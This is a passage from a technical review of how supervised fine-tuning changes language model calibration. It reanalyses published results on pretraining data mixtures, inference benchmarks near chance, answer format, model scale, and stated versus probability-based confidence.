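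SFT may disturb confidence equally on both kinds of task. This could still produce these results if the nine pretrained models had nearly the same confidence on inference but very different confidence on commonsense questions. We can't rule this out because the published results don't include the spread of confidence on each benchmark.

### The apparent reversal on inference

Fan and colleagues make the stronger claim that SFT reverses calibration on inference tasks. They base this on the correlation between accuracy and confidence across benchmarks, which doesn't measure calibration error.

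Averaged over mixtures, this measure differs greatly between categories. For science, it is between 0.75 and 0.83 at both sizes, before and after SFT. For commonsense, it stays near zero, and for semantic understanding, it is always negative. The high value for science is unsurprising because the category includes an easy and a hard version of the same school exam, ARC. A model can get a high value just by being more accurate and more confident on the easy version.

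The correlation between the nine mixtures' values before and after SFT also depends on the category:

| Model size | Commonsense | Science | Inference | Semantic understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | 0.73 | 0.62 | −0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.31 | −0.40 | 0.27 |

A negative correlation means that the mixtures with the best match between accuracy and confidence on inference before SFT tend to have the worst match afterwards. The 95% interval for −0.41 runs from about −0.84 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with a strong reversal, no relationship, or modest persistence. The correlation is nearly the same at both sizes, but this reduces the uncertainty only a little. Even if the two sizes were independent experiments, the combined interval would run from about −0.76 to 0.14 and still include zero.

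Each of the nine values is also fragile, because it is a correlation over only four benchmarks. The breakdown by share of code shows how much they move:

| Share of code | 240 million, before | 240 million, after | 1 billion, before | 1 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.32 | 0.19 |
| 35% | 0.66 | 0.12 | −0.64 | 0.71 |
| 45% | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Mixtures with 35% code had the highest value of the small models before SFT and the lowest afterwards. At the larger size, the same mixtures went from lowest to highest. It's hard to think of a property of the data that would cause both changes, but noise would easily produce them because each value is based on only four noisy points. The reversal is worth testing on more mixtures and inference benchmarks, but it isn't a good reason for a developer to pick the pretrained model with the worst score.

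The weak persistence of confidence on inference is better supported than the reversal, and there are several candidate explanations for it.

### Accuracy close to guessing

Perhaps models this small can't do inference. A model that can't tell whether one sentence follows from another still has to spread its probability over the labels, and it may do so according to how common each label word was in its training data. SFT could then change those probabilities a lot without teaching the model anything about inference.

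The accuracy figures are consistent with this. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) lists random-guessing accuracy as 33.3% on MNLI and CB, which have three labels, and 50% on QNLI and RTE, which have two, for an average of 41.7%. After SFT, the billion-parameter models that Fan and colleagues trained averaged between 43.2% and 44.1% on these four benchmarks, depending on the web collection, which is about two points above chance.

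Low accuracy also makes the accuracy-confidence correlation misleading here. If the options' probabilities add up to 1, a model that gives each option an equal chance has accuracy and confidence of about a third on the two benchmarks with three options and about a half on the two with two options. Its correlation across the four benchmarks would be close to 1, which looks like excellent calibration but reflects only the number of options.

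Yet guessing can't fully explain the difference. The semantic benchmarks offer two options each, so guessing scores 50%, and the same billion-parameter models averaged 52.4% to 52.8% on them. They were about as close to chance as on inference, but their confidence had a cross-stage correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.19 on inference. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the small models largely kept their ranking by confidence across stages (a correlation of 0.95) but not their ranking by accuracy (−0.31).

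The large models show the opposite pattern on inference. Their accuracy ranking persisted about as well as on science, with an average correlation of 0.63 for both, but their confidence ranking did not. A fixed preference for one label could produce this. If a model answers "yes" to almost every question both before and after SFT, its accuracy stays close to the share of questions whose answer is "yes", however confident it becomes. Counting how often the models chose each label would test this, but Fan and colleagues report only accuracy and confidence.

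### Benchmark data in the tuning set

SFT might also disturb confidence on inference because the tuning set, Tulu-v2-mix, contains inference questions. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of the set's 326,154 examples. Of these, 50,000 come from FLAN v2 (a collection of older language datasets rewritten as instructions), another 50,000 come from its chain-of-thought part, and 30,000 are FLAN questions to which GPT-4 added explanations. Together, these make up about 40% of the set.

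FLAN v2 contains many of the datasets behind the benchmarks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, name BoolQ, both versions of ARC and RTE as part of the tuning data. Their collection also absorbs the earlier one by Wei and colleagues, which covers more of the list. Between them, the two papers give these matches:

| Category | Benchmarks with matching datasets in FLAN |
|---|---|
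| Commonsense | HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA, BoolQ |
| Science | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA |
| Inference | MNLI, QNLI, RTE, CB |
| Semantic understanding | MultiRC, and a group of paraphrase tasks |

Every task category overlaps with the tuning set, so overlap alone can't explain why inference is different. HellaSwag has a matching dataset in the tuning set, yet confidence on it is the most stable of all.

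The amount of overlap might matter more. Besides the four benchmarks, FLAN includes several inference datasets, among them SNLI, WNLI and three rounds of ANLI, and training on any of these could change a model's answers on the others. But the 50,000 examples from FLAN v2 are sampled from more than 1,800 tasks, or fewer than 30 examples per task if spread evenly. Ivison and colleagues report totals by source, not by task, so the share of inference examples is unknown.

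This explanation would be easy to test. To measure accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets by type of task and, for each group they evaluated, tuned a separate model on all the others. To study confidence in the same way, one could remove the inference examples from Tulu-v2-mix, repeat SFT on the nine pretrained models and check whether their ranking on inference persists.

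### Tasks the pretrained model could already do

Persistence may depend more on what the model could do before tuning than on what the tuning set contains. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of the open model OLMo-1B. On some tasks, such as HellaSwag, the model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added nothing. On others, including MNLI and BoolQ, its accuracy stayed flat throughout pretraining and then rose sharply with fine-tuning.

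The fine-tuning for HellaSwag and BoolQ used the same Tulu collection as the experiment by Fan and colleagues, and the two sets of results agree well. In the small models, the confidence correlation is 0.93 for HellaSwag, which OLMo-1B learned in pretraining, and 0.16 for MNLI, which it didn't. Fan and colleagues classify BoolQ as commonsense, but its correlation is 0.54, while the other six benchmarks in that category are between 0.86 and 0.95. Grouping the benchmarks by what the model learned in pretraining, rather than by subject, accounts for BoolQ's lower correlation.

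Sun and Dredze also found that later checkpoints did better on MNLI after fine-tuning than earlier ones, even though all of them had scored equally poorly before it. Pretraining had improved the model in a way that those earlier scores didn't show. If data mixtures also produce differences that appear only after fine-tuning, a measurement before SFT could fail to predict how the tuned models rank on such tasks.

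This account is plausible, but Sun and Dredze measured accuracy, not confidence, and their checkpoints differ in the amount of pretraining, not in its data. They also tuned the MNLI model on 6,000 examples of that task alone, which is far more concentrated training than a general instruction set provides.

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on how prior knowledge affects calibration. They asked Llama 3 8B each OpenBookQA question several times and used its answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two datasets outside the tuning set. Replacing even one in five unknown questions with a known one made calibration worse.

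The training curves show that calibration differed because confidence on known questions kept rising after accuracy stopped improving at about 200 steps. Confidence eventually averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77 on known questions.

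SFT may therefore harm the level of calibration most on tasks a model already knows. This is consistent with the high correlations for commonsense and science. If every pretrained model knows most of the answers, SFT may simply raise their confidence by similar amounts, which makes each one overconfident but preserves their ranking. On a task the models have to learn, the change in confidence depends on how well each one learns it, so their ranking before SFT is a poor guide to their ranking afterwards. This would explain both patterns, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare pretraining mixtures, and their main experiments include no inference tasks. Their models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment began.

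Deleting known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. They had more success restraining confidence only on examples the model already predicts well, which cut the ECE of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary SFT. But label smoothing on every example also reduces ECE, so we can't tell from the 57% figure how much of the improvement comes from treating known and unknown examples differently.

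### Learning the form of an answer

SFT teaches a model what an answer should look like as well as which answer to give. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, a team that includes all three authors of the earlier RoBERTa study, separate the two. Format uncertainty is about how the response will begin, for example with an option letter or with "Let's think step by step". Answer uncertainty is about which option the model will choose once it is answering in a given format. The probability of a response is the product:

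$$P(\text{response}) = P(\text{format}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{format})$$

Suppose a pretrained model has a 30% chance of starting its answer with an option letter, and when it does, it picks B 60% of the time. The probability of B is then 18%. If B is right 60% of the time, the model looks underconfident by 42 points, although its choice among the options is calibrated. Training it to always start with a letter would raise the probability of B to 60% and remove the error.

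He et al. found this pattern in real models. Without worked examples in the prompt, pretrained Llama models gave the option letters little probability on MMLU and were underconfident. Five examples raised that probability and left the models well calibrated. The tuned versions, Vicuna (SFT only) and Llama-2-Chat (SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback), already tended to answer with a letter. They were overconfident with or without examples, so tuning had also changed their answer uncertainty.

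To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The probability of the opening bracket estimates how likely the model is to answer in this format, and the probability of the letter after it estimates the model's confidence in that option. They fine-tuned Llama 13B with LoRA to decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates, a task unlike MMLU. One run calculated the loss only on the bracket, another only on the letter, and a third on both.

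After training on the bracket alone, the model's accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU were close to those of the pretrained model with five examples in its prompt. Both runs that trained on the letter made the model overconfident. This is good causal evidence that learning a format needn't damage calibration, and that learning answers on a narrow task can damage it on other questions. However, the experiment covers only one model and one tuning task, and it doesn't fully separate learning the format from learning the answers, because training on either token also changed the probability of the other. He and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, because an open-ended answer has no bracket to train on.

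The distinction could explain the differences between categories. The task in HellaSwag is to continue a passage, which a pretrained model already does. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly improved a 137-billion-parameter model's performance on inference but helped on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, many of which amount to finishing a sentence. The answer to an inference question is a label such as "yes" or "neutral", which seldom follows a pair of sentences in ordinary text. The model's confidence in that label may therefore measure something different after SFT than it did before.

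How much the answer format matters depends on whether Fan and colleagues rescaled the options' probabilities to sum to 1, which is unknown. Rescaling cancels any format effect that all options share. For example, if B has a raw probability of 0.18 and the other letters have 0.12 between them, B's rescaled probability is 0.60 whether or not the model tends to answer with letters. Rescaling doesn't cancel a preference for one label over another, such as "yes" over "no".

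Regrouping the benchmarks by the form of their answers shows that, in the small models, confidence persists more on average when the options have content of their own, such as the end of a story or the name of a substance, than when they are labels. In their usual versions, ten of the twenty benchmarks have options with content. These are the four science benchmarks and all the commonsense ones except BoolQ. Their confidence correlations range from 0.76 to 0.95 and average 0.88. The correlations for the ten label benchmarks range from 0.01 to 0.78 and average 0.45, and only three of them reach 0.76.

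This division fits the small models better than the one between inference and everything else, since it also accounts for BoolQ and the two weakest semantic benchmarks. But it was chosen after the results were known, and the gap between the two groups almost disappears in the large models, where the averages are 0.45 and 0.37. It also doesn't explain why confidence persists much better on paraphrase questions, at 0.77, than on MNLI, since both require a label. And small models often haven't learned label tasks in pretraining, so the effect of a task's form is hard to separate from that of prior ability.

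Only two of these explanations are supported by controlled experiments. He et al. tested the effect of training on answers and on format, and Wang et al. tested the effect of familiar data. Both experiments measured how overconfident a single model becomes, not whether several models keep their ranking, and neither included inference tasks. The explanations based on guessing and on overlap with the tuning set rest on comparisons between published figures. A direct test would tune the same nine pretrained models on label tasks other than inference, then rank them by their confidence on MNLI. If the ranking changed as much as before, learning to answer with labels would be the likelier cause. If the ranking held, the inference examples would be the likelier cause.

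## Does persistence weaken as models grow?

Fan and colleagues measured persistence at two model sizes. From 240 million to 1 billion parameters, the average correlation between confidence before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fell from 0.66 to 0.41, while the same correlation for accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.59. If the correlation for confidence kept falling at larger sizes, comparing the confidence of pretrained candidates would soon give a developer almost no information about which would be the most confident after SFT.

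Fan and colleagues conclude that larger models go through "more extensive confidence reorganization" during SFT and end up with a separate pattern of confidence for each task. In their small models, a data mixture that raised confidence on one commonsense benchmark usually raised it on the others too. The average correlation was 0.73 in the small models and 0.24 in the large ones. For science benchmarks, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

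These figures suggest that confidence is more task-specific in the larger models, but it could have become so during pretraining. Alternatively, the nine large models may have differed less in confidence, in which case noise would weaken all of these correlations, both between benchmarks and between stages. Natural language inference doesn't fit the pattern, because the larger models were more consistent on it.

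### Where the fall comes from

The confidence correlation fell on 15 of the 20 benchmarks, rose on four and stayed the same on one. Nearly all of the fall came from the 11 commonsense and science benchmarks, where the average dropped from 0.85 to 0.43. The average over the other nine dropped only from 0.43 to 0.38. SIQA and PIQA accounted for 40% of the total fall, and without them the average over the remaining 18 benchmarks dropped from 0.63 to 0.46.

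The rise in the correlation for accuracy is much less convincing. It rose on 11 benchmarks and fell on eight, and three quarters of the net increase comes from MNLI and WinoGrande, where a negative correlation in the small models became positive in the large ones. Without those two, the average rises only from 0.58 to 0.60. So the contrast that Fan and colleagues call "inverse scaling" comes mostly from the fall in the correlation for confidence.

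Even that fall could be due to chance. With nine mixtures at each size, a drop from 0.66 to 0.41 on a single benchmark would be unremarkable. After the Fisher transformation, the drop averages 0.52 over all 20 benchmarks. Its 95% interval would exclude zero only if the 20 benchmarks provided as much information as about five independent ones. Whether they do is borderline, because confidence on different benchmarks moved closely together in the small models.

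### Twice as many passes over the tuning data

Size wasn't the only difference between the two sets of models. The main text of the paper gives five passes over the tuning data for all of them, but the settings in its appendix differ:

| SFT setting | 240 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 5 | 10 |
| Training steps | 6,365 | 12,730 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

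The appendix is probably right. Each step uses 256 examples, so 1,273 steps cover the 326,154 examples in the tuning set almost exactly once. The two step counts are 5 and 10 times 1,273, so the large models trained on each response twice as often as the small ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of longer tuning.

Longer tuning could well disturb the ranking, since confidence keeps changing over successive passes. How well confidence orders a model's outputs also keeps changing. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured this after each of ten passes, and the score, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, dropped by up to 0.29 from one pass to the next.

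Two things limit the concern. First, the large models were trained at half the learning rate. With AdamW, the optimiser Fan and colleagues used, the learning rate largely determines how far each step moves the weights, so twice as many steps of half the size give about the same total movement, although the model still has more chances to memorise each response. Second, most of the change may come early. *Confident in a Confidence Score* counted 43 statistically significant declines between the pretrained model and the end of SFT, but only two between the end of the first pass and the end of SFT. However, those runs stopped once further training no longer helped, so they are weak evidence about a run that continues for ten passes regardless.

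The missing comparison would take fairly little compute. It needs no new pretraining, only 18 more SFT runs, with ten passes for each of the nine small models and five for each of the nine large ones. Checkpoints from halfway through the existing large runs wouldn't be a good substitute, because the learning rate falls gradually over a run and is still about half its peak at that point. A complete five-pass run would end with the learning rate at its lowest value.

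The amount of pretraining is also in doubt. According to the main text, the small models were trained on 12 billion tokens and the large ones on 52 billion, about 50 per parameter at both sizes. The appendix lists 200,000 steps of 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which would be about 870 tokens per parameter for the small models and 210 for the large ones. If the appendix is right, the small models had four times as much training for their size, which might partly explain their stronger persistence.

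### Calibration error rises less in larger models

Fan and colleagues measured only whether the ranking persists. For the level of calibration error, the released models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point the other way. On MMLU with plain prompts, tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) less in the larger model of each family:

| Model | Increase in ECE | Accuracy after tuning | ECE after tuning, as a share of the error rate |
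|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 68.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 | 78.6% | 37% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 69.8% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.07 | 82.1% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.32 | 57.0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.12 | 74.4% | 87% |

The pattern also holds with the chat template. With P(True), it holds for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen, where the increase was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.10 in the larger.

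The last column shows why this is less reassuring than it looks. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The limit is 0.43 for a model that gets 57% of questions right and 0.18 for one that gets 82% right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, among the overconfident models they measured, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond what this limit imposes.

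Relative to that limit, the larger Llama and Gemma models are hardly better than the smaller ones, and only Qwen clearly improves with size. If the tuned models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE. This gives 0.94 and 0.93 for the two Qwen models, and 0.95 and 0.97 for the two Gemma models. After tuning, the larger models were about as confident as the smaller ones but were right more often. Their confidence also had less room to rise, because a well-calibrated pretrained model that knows more answers starts out more confident.

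*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same mechanism for stated confidence. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task, regardless of model size. Larger models had lower ECE because their accuracy was closer to that range.

A better comparison would hold the answers fixed. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, provide one for the released Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the tuned model's answer, first according to the tuned model and then according to its pretrained version. Both columns of ECE below concern the same answers, so accuracy is identical:

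| Size | ECE, tuned model's confidence | ECE, pretrained model's confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.229 |
| 14B | 0.269 | 0.066 | 0.202 |
| 32B | 0.266 | 0.054 | 0.212 |
| 72B | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.165 |

The extra error from tuning shrinks slowly as models grow, though not with every increase in size. A tenfold increase in parameters removed a little over a quarter of it. The larger models presumably answered more questions correctly, so the limit from the error rate may also explain some of that reduction.

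These models were trained with more than SFT. For one model, OLMo 2 7B, Tan and colleagues also tested the checkpoint after each post-training stage. ECE on TriviaQA was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after direct preference optimisation and 0.212 after the final reinforcement learning, so most of the error was present by the end of SFT. OLMo 2 also comes in 13 and 32 billion parameter versions, which could be used to test whether SFT contributes less as models grow.

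Some evidence suggests that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) studies stories, which have no right answer and so no error rate. It expresses the gap in uncertainty between models and writers as a ratio. From the smallest to the largest model in each of three families, with sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the ratio changed by at most 0.13 for the pretrained models and by 0.26 to 0.82 for the tuned ones. The part of the gap that tuning added shrank as models grew. This suggests that tuning narrows the output of larger models less, though the paper measures uncertainty about wording, and the result may not carry over to factual answers.

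Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that in models tuned for particular decisions, accuracy rose steadily with size but calibration showed no consistent trend. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested commercial models, found that the larger model in each generation had a lower (better) Brier score. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and *ConfidenceBench* did not compare the models with their pretrained versions.

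### Smaller shifts, less stable rankings

As models grow, SFT can raise their calibration error less and still make their ranking less stable. The rise in error depends on how far SFT moves confidence on average, while the ranking's stability depends on how much that shift varies between models, compared with how much the models differed before SFT.

Suppose three small models, pretrained on different mixtures, have mean confidences of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and SFT raises each by 0.25. The correlation between confidence before and after SFT is 1. Suppose three large models start at 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 and end at 0.68, 0.66 and 0.67. Their correlation is −0.5, although SFT changed none of them by more than 0.08. If each model's accuracy equalled its mean confidence before SFT and didn't change, the large models would have much smaller calibration errors after SFT than the small ones.

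In this example, losing the ranking would also matter little to a developer, because the best and worst of the large models differ by only 0.02 in confidence after SFT. To judge whether a correlation of 0.41 matters, a developer would need the spread of confidence across the nine tuned models, which has not been published.

The two bodies of evidence also barely overlap. One compares mixtures at 240 million and 1 billion parameters after SFT alone, while the other compares single released models from 4 to 72 billion, mostly after several stages of training. Neither measures whether mixtures keep their ranking at 7 billion parameters or more, which Fan and colleagues name as the next test. Their two model sizes are too few to establish a trend that could be extended to 70 billion.

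### Small models as guides to large ones

Developers who choose a mixture by training small models rely on a second kind of persistence, from small to large. Fan and colleagues tested this by comparing FineWeb-Edu, the web collection filtered for educational pages, with the lightly filtered RefinedWeb. For pretrained models, the effect of choosing FineWeb-Edu on accuracy was:

| Category | 240 million | 1 billion |
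|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | −0.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Science | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |
| Inference | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Semantic understanding | +1.0 points | −1.3 points |

The small models' results predicted the large models' results well for commonsense and science, but wrongly for inference. The effect of educational filtering on the accuracy-confidence correlation for inference also reversed with size. Filtering lowered the correlation by 0.80 at the small size, from 0.68 to −0.12, and raised it by 0.16 at the large size, from −0.26 to −0.10. Fan and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing data with small models.

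The warning is sensible, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. Each correlation covers only four benchmarks, and the average accuracies can shift easily. If the average weights the four benchmarks equally, a change of 11 correct answers out of 56 on CB would shift it by 4.9 points. If a model is mostly guessing, a change in which label it predicts most often could produce that shift. The RefinedWeb mixtures also use a different code collection, so filtering may not be the cause.

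The reversal seems to disappear after SFT, which matters more to a developer who will fine-tune the model anyway. After SFT, FineWeb-Edu had the lower accuracy-confidence correlation at both sizes, by 0.12 in the small models and 0.24 in the large ones. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy reversal on inference persists through SFT in weaker form, but in their table of averages FineWeb-Edu is slightly ahead at 1 billion parameters, with 44.1% against 43.2%.

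Some disagreement between model sizes may come from the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 pretraining datasets and found that a small change in the learning rate could reverse the ranking of two datasets. A small model did best with the DCLM collection at one learning rate, but at a slightly higher rate it did best with a version of DCLM that had more duplicates removed.

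Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by roughly

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where *g* is the gradient on the training data, *g*<sub>val</sub> the gradient on the held-out text, and *H* describes how the held-out loss curves. The first term is the benefit of data that resembles the held-out text. The second is usually a cost, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose one dataset lowers the loss by 2η − 8η² and another by 1.5η − 4η². At η = 0.1 the first is better, by 0.12 to 0.11. At η = 0.2 the second is, by 0.14 to 0.08.

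Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. The ranking of the 23 datasets from a 125-million-parameter model then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings were tuned separately for each dataset. With a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. Fan and colleagues used one learning rate for every mixture and both sizes, which may have suited some mixtures better than others.

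This remedy works for ranking datasets by loss, but it may not help with confidence. A small model trained so slowly learns much less and may score barely above chance on many benchmarks. Its confidence on those benchmarks could reflect a bias toward certain labels more than anything that would carry over to a larger model.

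## Does the answer change when the model writes its answer or states its confidence?

People chatting with a model see its written answers and, if they ask, its stated confidence, but not its option probabilities. Fine-tuning can affect these three differently. In a comparison on the same models, instruction tuning worsened the calibration of option probabilities in every case but often improved the calibration of stated confidence. For written answers, the main evidence is about ordering, meaning whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to improve ordering more often than it harms it.

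### Two kinds of confidence in the same answers

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three pretrained models and their released instruction-tuned versions on ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They rescaled each model's option probabilities to add up to 1 and took the likeliest option as its answer. Then they showed the model the question again, with that answer marked as selected, and asked for the probability that it was correct. Both kinds of confidence therefore concern the same answers, with the same accuracy. The expected calibration errors (ECE) were:

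| Benchmark | Model | Option probability, before | Option probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| ARC-Easy | Mistral 7B | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.119 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.085 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.044 | 0.213 | 0.408 | 0.298 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 0.012 | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
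| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.237 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.591 | 0.470 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | 0.051 | 0.152 | 0.249 | 0.276 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.159 |

For option probability, ECE rose in all nine comparisons, with the average rising from 0.049 to 0.132. The increase was very small for Llama on ARC-Easy and largest for Mistral on MMLU, where accuracy stayed at about 60%. For stated confidence, ECE fell in six comparisons and rose in three, with the average falling from 0.312 to 0.247.

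Stated confidence was still never better calibrated than option probabilities, though the two tied for the tuned Llama on ARC-Easy. Tuning narrowed the difference between them partly by making option probabilities less well calibrated.

The result for option probability agrees with earlier work. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?*, compared models, tasks, calibration metrics and ways of extracting confidence. Their first analysis suggested that alignment doesn't always harm calibration, but under stricter conditions they found that it consistently did. Proskurina and colleagues tested released models, so their results don't isolate the effect of SFT.

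### Confidence that starts too low

Tuning raised both the option probabilities and the stated confidence in all nine comparisons. Before tuning, the option probabilities were close to the models' accuracy, so raising them mostly produced overconfidence. Stated confidence was usually far too low, so raising it brought it closer to accuracy.

Qwen on CommonsenseQA is the most extreme case. The pretrained model got 85.2% of the questions right but stated an average confidence of 27.4%. After tuning, it got 82.5% right and stated an average confidence of 39.0%, so it was still badly underconfident, but less so. Its option probabilities had an ECE of only 0.016 before tuning, so they had almost no room to improve.

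Pretrained models probably state such odd numbers because they are trained to continue text, and the number that usually follows a prompt like this need not reflect the model's chance of being right. Proskurina and colleagues also restricted the output to a number, so the model had to write one even if it would normally have continued differently.

Llama's stated confidence hardly depended on the benchmark at all:

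| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Stated confidence before | Accuracy after | Stated confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 49.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 46.8% | 75.9% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 48.2% | 68.4% | 91.8% |

On every benchmark, the pretrained model's stated confidence averaged about 48% and the tuned model's about 91%. Whether tuning lowered ECE depended mainly on which average was closer to the model's accuracy. ECE fell on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was closer to 91%, and rose on MMLU, where it was closer to 48%.

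A model that wrote "90.4%" after every ARC-Easy answer, right or wrong, would have an ECE of 0.082, so the tuned model's ECE of 0.085 doesn't show that its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the difference between mean confidence and accuracy but add up in ECE, so the size of each can be calculated from the two numbers. Across the nine comparisons, the average error from underconfidence fell from 0.246 to 0.099, and the average error from overconfidence rose from 0.067 to 0.148.

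This also explains why Mistral's ECE on MMLU fell slightly even though its mean stated confidence rose from 84.9% to 91.5%, even further above its accuracy of about 60%. Tuning reduced the error from underconfidence by 0.039 and increased the error from overconfidence by 0.027.

Underconfidence and overconfidence have different consequences, even when they are the same size. If a system sends low-confidence answers to a person for checking, underconfidence adds right answers that didn't need it, while overconfidence lets wrong ones through. The overconfidence may be worse in an ordinary chat, because models state higher confidence in answers that appear in their own turn.

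Ranking models by how well calibrated their option probabilities are can also give the wrong ranking for stated confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the pretrained Qwen had the best calibrated option probabilities of the three models but the worst calibrated stated confidence. Its stated confidence was still the worst calibrated after tuning.

### More similar replies

A third way to measure confidence is agreement between replies. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five written explanations for each question and measured how much their wording overlapped. The overlap was greater after tuning in all nine comparisons.

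Variety drops partly because tuned models write longer explanations and may choose different answers. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only CommonsenseQA questions where both versions chose the same answer, with the explanations cut to equal length. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop in variety shrank from 0.080 to 0.036 for Qwen, from 0.088 to 0.069 for Mistral and from 0.041 to 0.012 for Llama.

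Five explanations that follow the same line of reasoning are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Similar wording alone doesn't show that explanations agree on an answer.

### A measure of ordering for written answers

A translation or a written answer can be partly right, so researchers can't simply compare confidence with the share of right answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* instead measures whether outputs with higher confidence are better. It covers translation from English to Afrikaans, question answering on SQuAD, and school mathematics on GSM8K. It scores translations and SQuAD answers by their overlap with a reference, and mathematics answers by whether the final answer matches exactly.

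The six models are BART, Flan-T5, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen2.5 14B. Some, such as Flan-T5, had already been instruction-tuned, so "before SFT" doesn't always mean a purely pretrained model. The researchers tuned each model separately on each task, with three random seeds, and calculated 12 confidence scores. Some use token probabilities, some compare several outputs for the same input, and three combine both.

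The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, one discards outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of those that remain. If confidence is informative, that average should rise. The area under the resulting curve is then compared with the areas from discarding outputs at random and from discarding the worst ones first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{confidence}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

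A PRR of 1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose a model gives four answers which, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Their average quality is 0.5. Discarding the least confident answer raises it to 0.67, discarding the next lowers it to 0.5, and discarding a third raises it to 1. The mean of these four values is 0.67. Discarding the wrong answers first would give 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.79, and random discarding gives 0.5 on average. The PRR is the model's gain over random discarding (0.17) divided by the largest possible gain (0.29), or about 0.57.

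PRR depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether SFT changed the size of the calibration error, although the paper calls a high PRR good calibration.

### Why the count of 112 declines is misleading

*Confident in a Confidence Score* reports 112 declines and 104 improvements across 216 comparisons (12 scores, six models and three tasks). These counts are misleading because they treat measures of uncertainty as measures of confidence.

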